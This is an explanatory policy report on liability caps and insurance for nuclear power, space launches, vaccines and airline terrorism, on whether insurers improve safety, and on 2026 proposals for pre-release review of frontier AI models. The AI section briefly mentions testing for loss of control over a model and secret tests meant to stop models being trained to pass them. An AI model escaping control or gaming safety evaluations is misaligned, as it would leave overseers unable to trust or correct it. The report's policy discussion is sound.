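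The table gives the amounts for July 2025 from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount available |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | A pool of private insurers | $500 million per site |
| Payments after an accident | Owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion |
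| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to about $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million |
| Anything more | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed amount |

The first layer comes from American Nuclear Insurers, an insurance pool and the only seller of this cover in the United States. The law requires each site to buy the most liability insurance commercially available, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), so the $500 million is roughly the most that private insurers will offer. A single-reactor site pays an average premium of about $1.1 million a year.

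Owners pay nothing into the second layer until an accident uses up the first. If an accident caused $5.5 billion of damage, the pool would pay $500 million and the owners would split the other $5 billion equally, at about $53 million per reactor. Each year they would pay at most about $25 million per reactor, so collecting the full $158 million would take more than six years.

The layers add up to a little over $16 billion, which is also the limit on liability. Above that, the law commits Congress to consider further relief but doesn't guarantee victims any particular amount. Victims could not claim on their own property insurance, because American property policies exclude nuclear accidents.

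The scheme has had one serious test, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The pools had $140 million available. Their adjusters quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and the pools also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. The pools paid about $71 million in all, including legal costs, although the last lawsuit did not end until 2003. This is good evidence that the first layer works, but the accident released little radiation, and owners never had to pay into the second layer.

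The 2011 Fukushima accident was far larger. In December 2023 the Japanese government raised its cost estimate to ¥23.4 trillion, roughly $160 billion at the time. About ¥8 trillion of that was for dismantling the damaged plant, which Price-Anderson would not cover. The rest, mostly compensation and decontamination, came to more than $100 billion, over six times the American limit. A similar accident in the United States could leave about $90 billion in losses above the limit, which victims would bear unless Congress covered them.

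The NRC separately requires owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance per site to pay for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor. That is also a small fraction of the expected cost of the same work at Fukushima.

### What the liability limit is worth

Because reactor owners don't pay for cover above the limit, economists treat it as a subsidy. Their estimates of its value vary widely:

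- Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, put it at about $22 million a year per reactor under the law as amended in 1988.
- Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment on that paper, corrected the calculation and got about $2.3 million.
- The Congressional Budget Office (2008), in *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity*, estimated about $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of power from a new reactor.

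For 95 reactors, the three figures come to about $2.1 billion, $220 million and $57 million a year. They are in different years' dollars, but adjusting for inflation would widen the gap between the highest and the lowest.

Dubin and Rothwell started from the premiums that insurers charged for limited cover and extrapolated to much larger accidents. Those premiums say little about the largest accidents, because the insurers would pay the same amount whether the damage was $1 billion or $100 billion. Any estimate therefore depends on assumptions about accidents that have hardly ever happened. The table shows how much the expected loss above the limit varies with those assumptions:

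| Yearly chance per reactor | $10 billion above the limit | $100 billion above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | $10 million |

The world's power reactors have had two accidents on the largest scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation, or about one per 10,000 reactor-years. If such an accident caused $90 billion of damage above the limit, this rate would make the subsidy about $9 million a year per reactor, between the two highest estimates. Two accidents are too few to establish a rate, and American plants may be safer than the world average, but the record gives some reason to doubt the lowest estimate. A private insurer would also add a large risk load.

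### Whether the limit makes owners careless

Critics of the limit worry about moral hazard. If an accident did $100 billion of damage, the reactor's owner would owe about $166 million after the insurance ran out, the same amount as the owner of a reactor that had no part in the accident. The company that can do most to prevent an accident therefore has little financial reason to consider most of the harm to the public.

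Removing the limit would change less than this suggests. Few owners could pay $100 billion, so most would go bankrupt and leave victims unpaid. Shavell makes this point about companies that can do more harm than they can pay for. With or without the limit, an owner also stands to lose a reactor worth billions of dollars and face a huge clean-up bill. The limit matters most for large companies that could pay many billions more than the law requires.

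Defenders of the scheme argue that the shared layer makes owners police one another. A company with 20 reactors could owe more than $3 billion for a mistake at someone else's plant. Its engineers also understand reactors better than most insurers do, so they are more likely to notice a badly run one. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants.

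But the institute is weak evidence for the effect of shared liability. Owners already shared liability before the accident, at up to $5 million per reactor, and had not created anything similar. The expected payment is also still modest. If each reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a severe accident each year, the whole group has a chance of about 1 in 1,000, and the expected payment is about $150,000 a year per reactor. Owners probably worry more that an accident anywhere would turn the public against nuclear power and lead regulators to close their own plants.

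### Insurance for space launches

A rocket that goes off course could fall on people who have nothing to do with the launch. Under treaties from 1967 and 1972, the launching country is liable for damage to other countries, so the US government could have to pay even when a private company is at fault. In 1988 Congress set up a system for sharing the cost, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025).

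The FAA licenses the launches and decides how much liability insurance each company needs. To set the amount, it calculates a maximum probable loss, which eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities* defines as the greatest loss "reasonably expected to result" from the launch. This includes harm to the public that has at least a 1 in 10 million chance of happening, and losses involving government property and staff that have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance.

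The agency uses a catastrophe model to simulate ways the flight could fail, where the debris would land and how many people it would hit. It then finds the number of casualties at the threshold probability and multiplies it by $3 million. If there is a 1 in 10 million chance of 30 or more casualties, for example, the company needs about $90 million of cover, plus an amount for damaged property. The law limits the requirement to $500 million, or to the most cover available on the world market at a reasonable price if that is less.

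The government may pay up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars (about $3.1 billion in 2017) for claims above the required insurance. The company is liable for anything beyond that. The government pays only if Congress approves a compensation plan and provides the money, and it doesn't cover a company's own wilful misconduct. The arrangement was due to expire in September 2025, but Congress extended it to September 2028 in a defence bill, according to SpaceNews.

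The FAA based the 1 in 10 million threshold on its safety rules and its view of what Congress intended, not on insurance data. The FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility Aerospace Rulemaking Committee* (2024), a report by an industry committee, quotes the agency's explanation from 1996. Safety rules already kept the chance of a casualty among the public to about 1 in a million. If the FAA had used that figure as the threshold, the probable loss would have been zero and companies would have needed no insurance, which the agency did not think Congress had intended. It chose a lower probability to get a "reasonable and measurable" amount.

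The committee wants to move the threshold from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million, which would reduce the insurance required. It points out that about 1,000 American launches since 1986 have injured no bystanders. By the rule of three, however, that record shows only that the injury rate is probably below about 1 in 333 launches, so it cannot help in choosing between the two thresholds. The committee has a better argument in its complaint that the FAA will not let companies see how it does the calculation.

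The $3 million figure is probably too low. It has not changed since 1986, and the committee cites an average of $5.2 million for deaths in private and business flying. The committee still recommends keeping $3 million, partly because a higher figure would raise premiums. According to *May the Fourth Be Well Insured* (2017), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), contractors hired by the FAA found problems with the FAA's estimates of casualties, property damage and the cost of a casualty. If the required insurance is too low, taxpayers carry more of the risk.

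Private insurers could cover more of the risk from commercial space launches. GAO's *Commercial Space Launches* (2012) found that they would generally provide up to $500 million of cover per launch, while the FAA required an average of $99 million. Premiums were about 1% of the amount insured. The government's cover above the required insurance therefore also helps American launch companies compete, especially since China, France and Russia put no limit on their own cover. By 2012, no claim anywhere had been large enough to reach a government's share. GAO also warned that private cover could quickly shrink or become more expensive after a large loss.

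### The swine flu vaccine

In March 1976, after a swine flu outbreak among soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. Four manufacturers were to make 200 million doses. On June 25 an insurance industry representative told health officials that the manufacturers would not get liability cover and that their existing policies would end in five days. One official was incredulous and another laughed, according to *Liability*, a chapter of Neustadt and Fineberg's history of the programme.

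Officials considered the vaccine safe. The insurers worried less about large awards to injured people than about the legal costs they would have to pay to defend the manufacturers. They could not estimate how many people would sue after a campaign on that scale, even without a good case. Courts had also been expanding manufacturers' liability. In 1974 a federal appeals court upheld a $200,000 award to a baby who had caught polio after a vaccination, although experts had testified that the vaccine was not responsible.

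Under pressure from Congress, insurers proposed three pools in July. *Legislation*, the next chapter, says that only one was a complete plan, and it was very expensive. Its sponsors found American insurers to cover the first layer of losses but no insurer anywhere to cover losses above $12.5 million per manufacturer. Meanwhile, the manufacturers kept the vaccine in bulk and would not bottle it.

Congress passed a law in August that made the federal government the defendant in any claim over the vaccine. The government could still recover money from a negligent manufacturer. This removed the legal costs insurers had feared, so they agreed to cover the manufacturers for negligence and kept $8.5 million in premiums.

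Vaccinations began on October 1 and stopped on December 16, after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, among vaccinated people. The feared epidemic never came. GAO's *Processing of Claims Resulting From the Swine Flu Program* counted almost 4,000 claims and 1,000 lawsuits from 45 million vaccinations. The government had paid about $100 million in damages by 1988, and the manufacturers had paid nothing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firms Seeking an AIDS Vaccine Ask Protection* (1988).

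That is a little over $2 per person vaccinated, which the government could easily have added to the price of a dose if anyone had known the figure in 1976. It also averages about $25 million per manufacturer, twice the limit insurers had refused to exceed. The insurers' caution looks reasonable, especially since the programme reached fewer than a quarter of the people it was meant for.

Congress repealed the 1976 provisions in 1978, but the government kept handling claims for years. Later laws took a different approach, which *Products in a Pandemic* attributes to the government's unlimited exposure under the 1976 scheme. A 1986 law on childhood vaccines set up a scheme that compensates victims without requiring them to prove fault, but limits how much they can receive. A 2005 law limits lawsuits over vaccines and drugs used in emergencies and sends victims to a separate compensation programme.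 By mid-2024 that programme had decided 3,483 claims and found only 92 eligible, according to ABC News' *Vaccine Injury Claims Spiked During COVID*.

### Airline war cover after September 11

Before September 2001, airlines could buy cheap insurance against war and terrorism. After the attacks, insurers cancelled this cover on seven days' notice, as their policies allowed. They then offered only $50 million of cover for injuries and damage outside the aircraft, a small amount compared with the destruction in New York. Airlines needed liability cover to land at airports and to keep their leased aircraft, so the cancellations could have grounded much of the industry.

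After the September 11 attacks, governments in several countries took on some of the risk. The FAA began insuring American airlines against liability to people on the ground, and Congress extended the cover to passengers and aircraft in 2002. Tang and Webel (2014) note in *Aviation War Risk Insurance* that the government based its premiums on prices from before the attacks and covered losses with no deductible. Private insurers could hardly compete with those terms.

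*Aviation Terror Insurance Capacity Increases* (PropertyCasualty360, 2008) reports that private insurers were increasingly willing to cover terrorism again by 2008, and that the United States was one of only a few countries where the government still provided this cover. The American programme continued until December 11, 2014, more than 13 years after the September 11 attacks. Insurers had good reason to withdraw in 2001, when nobody knew whether more attacks would follow, but that uncertainty does not explain why the government was still selling cover a decade later. The cover was cheap, which gave airlines a reason to keep asking Congress for extensions.

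According to the Congressional Research Service, the Obama administration proposed a narrower arrangement in 2014. The government would permanently insure airlines against nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological attacks, and could offer full war cover for 90 days after a widespread disruption of the insurance market. As of that September, no bill in Congress included the plan.

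## Whether insurers make dangerous technologies safer

An insurer loses money when its customers have accidents, so it has a reason to make them more careful. But customers have less reason to be careful once someone else will pay, a problem called moral hazard. Legal scholars disagree about how often the first effect outweighs the second.

### The case for insurers as regulators

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the best-known case for insurers in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). They argued that insurers already do much of the work of safety regulators, and sometimes do it better, because they have more data and lose money when they misjudge a risk.

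Insurers' main tool is price. If sprinklers would cut a factory's expected fire losses by $15,000 a year, its insurer can take $12,000 off the premium for installing them and still gain $3,000. A factory that can install and maintain sprinklers for $8,000 a year will do so, but one that would have to pay $20,000 will not. A regulation requiring sprinklers everywhere would force the second factory to install them too, even though they would cost more than they saved.

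Insurers have other ways to reduce losses. In a shorter version of the article, published by the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue describe pollution insurers sending engineers to landfills and product liability insurers reviewing designs and quality controls. Car insurers often give a 20% discount for LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so each device also protects other people's cars. The device's owner isn't rewarded for that protection, but an insurer that covers many of those cars pays fewer theft claims. American car insurers also fund an institute that crash-tests new models, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags.

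Insurance can also help when a company could not pay for all the harm it might do. The company in the earlier example, with $10 million in assets, had no financial reason to spend $50,000 a year to prevent a $100 million accident. If the law required it to buy $100 million of liability cover, its premium would have to include the full expected loss of $100,000 a year, and it could save far more than $50,000 a year by removing the danger. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the company has removed it.

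### The case against

Two other law professors, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers mostly limit the carelessness that insurance creates. A deductible, for example, gives a customer a reason to be careful only by leaving part of the loss uninsured, but a customer with no insurance would have even more reason.

They also doubt that insurers gain much from preventing losses. Suppose an insurer spends $100,000 on engineers who show a customer how to cut its expected losses by $40,000 a year. The insurer keeps the saving until the policy comes up for renewal, usually after a year. A rival that spent nothing on engineers can then offer a premium $40,000 lower, and the first insurer has to match it or lose the customer. The first insurer therefore loses $60,000 on advice that would have paid for itself in two and a half years.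 Research has the same problem, because competitors can use the results. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites studies in which monopoly insurers invested more in preventing losses, as one would expect if this argument is right.

Liability insurers can also reduce claims without reducing harm. An insurer might pay for lawyers who teach the customer to keep damaging facts out of its records, rather than for safer equipment. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks and broadly favours using insurance to make AI safer, considers this the most severe way that approach can fail.

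It is hard to tell which side is right because careful people are more likely to accept an insurer's scrutiny. In one American study that Trout cites, drivers who let their insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount were already safer than average, and they became another 30% safer once monitored. Few studies of industrial insurance separate the two effects this clearly.

### Steam boilers

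According to Munich Re, a steam boiler exploded in the United States almost every four days in the 1850s, and many factory owners expected to lose a boiler and a worker or two. In 1857 several young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, formed a club that often discussed the problem, and some of them later founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. An association in Manchester, England, had been inspecting boilers since 1855 but at first paid nothing if one exploded. The Hartford company both inspected boilers and insured them, so it had to pay when its inspectors missed a defect and the boiler exploded.

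In January 1871 the inspectors examined 1,030 boilers, 363 of them from the inside. They found 431 defects and considered 163 of them dangerous, about one for every six boilers. Of the dangerous defects, 25 were fractures, according to a report reprinted in HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023). An inspector could see a cracked plate, and the company could refuse to insure the boiler until the owner had it repaired.

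National figures don't show how many explosions this prevented. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reports that the company counted 170 explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555. That was about one explosion every two days, twice the rate of the 1850s, but the country had many more boilers by then, and the later count was probably more complete. A fair test would compare insured boilers with uninsured ones of similar age and use. Even without that comparison, finding 163 dangerous defects in a month very likely prevented some explosions.

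### Fire

Starting in 1894, fire insurers got around the research problem by jointly funding an electrical testing laboratory in Chicago that became Underwriters Laboratories. Manufacturers could put its label on products that passed its tests, so even an underwriter who knew nothing about wiring could check for the label.

Insurers also developed many of the fire standards that lawmakers later wrote into building codes, and they still give discounts for sprinklers and smoke detectors. A surveyor can easily see whether a building has them, and fires are common enough to show that these devices work. The Cato Institute article calls the reduction in deaths and damage dramatic.

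It is less clear how much of that reduction insurers caused. Cities also improved their water supplies and fire brigades, and once a standard became law, uninsured owners had to meet it too. Insurers probably did more good by working out the rules than by adjusting premiums, and they relied on governments to enforce the rules.

### Nuclear power

American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers reactor owners' liability, employs engineers to inspect the plants and recommend improvements. The pool's *Engineering for Safety* describes these visits as a supplement to those of the NRC and the industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Because the pool has no competitors, it can pay to make its customers safer without the risk of then losing them to another insurer.

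The pool uses an engineering rating factor to adjust each plant's premium for its radiation exposure, regulatory record, significant events and the condition of its containment. When the average premium was about $800,000 a year, the factor could lower it by up to 20% or raise it by up to 30%, a range of $400,000. A large reactor that produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day and sells them at $40 each earns that much in ten hours. Its owner therefore has a much stronger financial reason to avoid a shutdown than to improve its rating.

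Trout reports that the factor correlates with NRC assessments and with the institute's usually confidential safety index, which suggests that the pool can recognise a badly run plant. But some of that agreement is automatic, because the factor already includes the plant's regulatory record. The correlation also doesn't show that the pool notices anything the other inspectors miss.

Insurers may have judged the average risk of a reactor accident better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years, while the government's main estimate was once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents supported the insurers' estimate. However, premiums normally include a charge for uncertainty, so the study may have overstated the risk insurers expected. Even a good estimate of the average doesn't identify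 which plant is most likely to have an accident.

The pool has reason to concentrate on the claims it is most likely to pay. *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in Reducing Occupational Radiation Exposure* (1980) explains that the pool inspected radiation protection for workers because claims over routine exposure were becoming a more realistic source of losses. These inspections may well have protected workers. But the pool pays at most $500 million per site, so it has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond that amount.

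Plant owners also insure the plants themselves against damage through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. It considers the institute's plant ratings when it sets premiums, and it has its own panel of nuclear engineers. After a large loss it can charge each member up to ten times its annual premium, though it has never done so, according to a credit-rating notice on Business Wire. Members therefore have a financial interest in how well the others run their plants.

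No American reactor has had as serious an accident since Three Mile Island, but the NRC also tightened its rules and the institute began its own inspections, so nobody can say how much insurers contributed. John Gudgel's dissertation, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022), drew on nuclear, pollution and health care cases and reached the fairly modest conclusion that insurance can improve safety.

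### Cyberattacks

American officials hoped from early on that cyber insurance would improve security. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market. The idea was that insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked, then give discounts to companies that adopted them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that this mostly didn't happen.

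Insurers relied on long questionnaires instead of technical inspections. They might ask whether a company used multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password. A company could say yes even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Most insurers set prices mainly by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security had little reason to expect a lower premium.

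In 2019 and 2020, a surge in ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, surprised insurers. They raised premiums sharply, and some now refuse to cover companies without certain security controls. One customer said in a survey reported by SC Media that its insurer would drop it unless it adopted multi-factor authentication within a year. In the same survey, 76% of customers said better defences had helped them qualify for cover, and 67% said better defences had lowered their premiums. The survey is some evidence that insurers now influence security more than Schwarcz and Wolff suggest, although it relies on customers' own accounts.

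A few good controls could prevent many losses, since ransomware and email fraud make up 80–90% of claims, according to Dark Reading's *Cyber Insurance* (2024). Change Healthcare, an American medical billing company, had no cyber insurance and did not require multi-factor authentication when criminals attacked it in February 2024. The attack cost its parent company at least $872 million.

Cyber insurers' results don't show whether the new requirements worked, because insurers can apparently make money without making their customers much safer. Claims rose sharply as a share of premiums in 2020 and 2021, then fell back to earlier levels. But raising premiums lowers that share even if the requirements prevent no attacks. Insurers have also protected themselves by excluding some catastrophic attacks from coverage. In 2017, claims were only 32% of premiums, even though the NotPetya attack alone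 caused about $3 billion in insured losses.

The Geneva Association (2026), the insurance industry's think tank, believes that insurers influence their customers' security. It also reports that the median annual loss from a breach has risen 15-fold in 15 years, to nearly $3 million. Losses might have grown even faster without insurance, so the rise doesn't prove that insurance failed. But *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) concludes that most policies still encourage companies to manage the consequences of an attack instead of preventing it.

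Unlike fires and boilers, criminals also respond to insurance. They have more reason to attack if they expect an insurer to pay the ransom. *Third Party Moral Hazard* (2019) explains that deductibles and required precautions are poor remedies because they are meant to change the customer's behaviour, not the criminal's. Insurers may also avoid collecting detailed reports of an attack because they fear that people suing the customer will obtain them. Without these reports, insurers lack the information they would need to prevent future attacks.

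### What helps insurers reduce harm

Insurers learn most from losses that are rare for each customer but common across all customers. A factory owner might see one boiler explosion in a lifetime, while the Hartford company could study 170 in a year. Trout puts more weight on severity, arguing that insurers work hardest on catastrophic risks because they can't afford to wait and learn from claims. In the studies Trout cites, insurance appears to have reduced oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but sometimes increased minor, frequent pollution. Storage tanks fit both views, because a leak can ruin one owner while an insurer with thousands of tanks sees many leaks. Nuclear insurers have very few accidents to learn from and must rely much more on their engineers' judgement.

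The insurer also has to be able to see whether the customer is taking precautions, and to keep checking, because boilers corrode and an employee can switch off a security control the day after an inspection. Regular inspections are expensive, so insurers do them mainly for large customers. A $50,000 inspection may be worthwhile on a $1 million premium but not on a $20,000 one.

For insurers to make a technology safer, preventing harm must also be the cheapest way to avoid paying claims. Where a company is liable only if it was careless, its insurer may save money by helping it appear careful. Appearing careful helps much less under strict liability, which applies regardless of fault. Under either rule, long delays before claims weaken the insurer's incentive to prevent harm. Workers who breathed asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s often sued decades later, when raising premiums could no longer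 change how companies had treated them.

Finally, customers need to pay less when they are more careful. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which helps pay for spills, is funded mainly by a fixed tax on each barrel of oil, so a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one.

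## Proposals to require approval before a frontier AI model is released

Aircraft and drug makers need a regulator's approval before they can sell a new product, but no U.S. federal law requires the same of companies that build frontier AI. In 2026, founders of two leading AI companies proposed systems of outside review, and members of Congress wrote several bills that would let the government stop a release.

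Some of these proposals would keep a model off the market until a regulator had accepted the evidence, as the FAA and the FDA do. Others would let the company release the model unless the government could show that it was dangerous. This second approach gives the government weaker control, though its supporters sometimes compare it to the FAA's.

### A process copied from aircraft certification

*Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the FAA's type certification process to frontier AI, step by step. Its hypothetical Federal AI Administration would oversee any model that a company plans to train with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The number of operations, called training compute, is a rough guide to how capable a model will be. A company can estimate it before training starts, and a regulator can check it.

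The company would apply for permission to train the model, describing the design, the abilities it expected the model to develop and how it would protect the model from theft. During training, the company and the regulator would write a certification basis, as manufacturers and regulators do for an aircraft, and the company would plan an experiment to show that the model met each requirement. If the results satisfied the regulator, it would issue a document stating how the company could deploy the model and which safeguards it had to keep.

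The process starts before training because a model can do harm without being on sale. A thief who copies its weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model.

Writing the certification basis would be the hardest step. The FAA has decades of standards for wings and engines, but no comparable standards exist for AI. *Certified Safe* acknowledges this and urges companies and agencies to start developing better tests. It also warns that a compute threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. By late 2023, a model with 7 billion parameters was outscoring the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion.

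### Anthropic's framework

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed. He had earlier favoured laws that only made companies disclose their safety work, because the dangers were still unclear. By mid-2026 he thought AI's skill at hacking had made the dangers clear enough, and he called for regulation modelled on agencies like the FAA, with the power to block or reverse a release.

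Anthropic (2026) published a detailed framework in June. It would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report every six months, and an outside evaluator would publish a review of it.

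A government agency could act if the company had not done this work or if either assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could also act if the evaluator was unqualified, was too close to the company, or had too little time or access. The agency could fine the company, bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

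Under the framework, lawmakers could also limit the agency's discretion by requiring it to go to court or by forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the risk. The second limit would be a serious weakness, because the agency could do nothing if the evaluator missed a danger that government specialists could see.

Anthropic later shared a draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge.

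This reverses the burden of proof used in aviation, where the manufacturer must show that its design is safe. *Certified Safe* argues that a regulator with the power to force recalls controls releases in practice, because a company will not launch a product that it expects to have to recall. This argument is persuasive if the agency can act quickly on its own judgement, but less so if it must win a lawsuit first.

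Amodei proposed further measures on November 30, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The measures include risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and evaluators who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing development was not enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control.

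### An industry-funded standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal oversight. The AI industry would probably provide most of the money, so that the body could afford the computing power and specialists it needed.

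Hassabis proposed that companies at first voluntarily submit models for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. This second stage would be approval regulation, but he gave no date for it.

The body would use scores on a set of benchmarks to decide which models to cover. These scores are a better measure of what a model can do than training compute, and using them would bring in a powerful model that a small company had trained cheaply. But a regulator can score a model only once it exists, so it cannot use benchmarks to decide which training runs to watch.

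The FDA also depends on fees from the companies it regulates, but its reviewers are government employees and Congress wrote the standard they apply. Hassabis's body would write the tests itself, at first in consultation with the companies that would have to pass them. He wanted it to eventually develop its own secret tests, partly so that companies could not train their models to pass them.

### Examiners inside the companies

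*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy document from November 2026, takes its examples from nuclear plants, laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and weapons factories. It proposes that federal agencies create a scale of hazard levels for AI within six months and set the safeguards for each level. Teams of federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models and buildings, and check the safeguards while models are still in development.

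Examiners who observe a model during its development have less to learn about it in the short time before release. But the document does not specify whether they could stop a release, or who else could.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) describes a similar arrangement with a second team. The company would notify the government 45 days before using a new model internally. Specialists from a national laboratory, each responsible for one kind of risk, would then test it alongside the resident examiners. Because the specialists would test every company's models, they could compare the models and would be less likely to grow loyal to one company.

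| Proposal | Models covered | When review happens | Who tests | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Before training, during it and before release | The company, under the regulator's supervision | The regulator, by withholding approval |
| Anthropic | Over 10²⁵ operations, from companies with large AI revenue or spending | At regular intervals | The company and an outside evaluator | A government agency, perhaps only through a court |
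| Hassabis | High scores on benchmarks | Up to 30 days before release | The standards body, with federal agencies and laboratories | Nobody at first, later the standards body |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | The most advanced models | While the company builds the model | Federal examiners inside the company | Not stated |

### Review under the Trump administration

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 told federal agencies to develop a voluntary review. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that agencies could examine certain models, if the developer agreed, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance before release.

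In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. The accord is voluntary and relies mainly on measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). A White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside auditors.

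In practice, the government may have more control than these documents suggest. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write that a bill requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, companies already need the government's consent, but no statute specifies what they have to prove or how they can appeal.

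### The bills in Congress

Three broad bills were under discussion in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, is the proposal closest to the FDA's system. A company would need a licence before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing.

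The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Regulators could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require people to oversee its research. Hashim and colleagues consider the bill the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, when a company might already have released several new models. The bill is still a discussion draft, and its sponsors include one Republican, Celeste Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Maloy as saying that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before a wide release.

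Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding proposal, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026) and required the larger developers to have an independent audit every year.

A narrower bill from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. The company would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway, a weakness the bill shares with the 1938 drug law.

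Some lawmakers prefer not to require approval. In September, senators were debating a duty of care, under which the Commerce Secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). Representative Pramila Jayapal's much stricter framework would require AI companies to hold a federal charter, as national banks do, and renew it every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that she has not introduced it as a bill.

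The Democrats will control both chambers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. With every Democrat in favour, a bill would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override a veto. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks overcoming a filibuster is probably possible, but overriding a veto would be hard without weakening the bill.

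### How independent the evaluators are

Most of these plans depend on outside evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that AI companies have so far either tested their own models or chosen who tests them. An evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The federation proposes a separate organisation to accredit and fund evaluators.

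Anthropic calls the problem "evaluator shopping". It suggests that the government rate evaluators on rigour and assign the best ones to companies at random, at least when the stakes are high. Companies could pay into a common fund, and evaluators could be required to wait before taking a job with a developer. Random assignment is probably the most valuable of these ideas, because evaluators could not win more work by pleasing a company.

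Evaluators also need access to the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI make much less use of confidential information than audits in established industries do.

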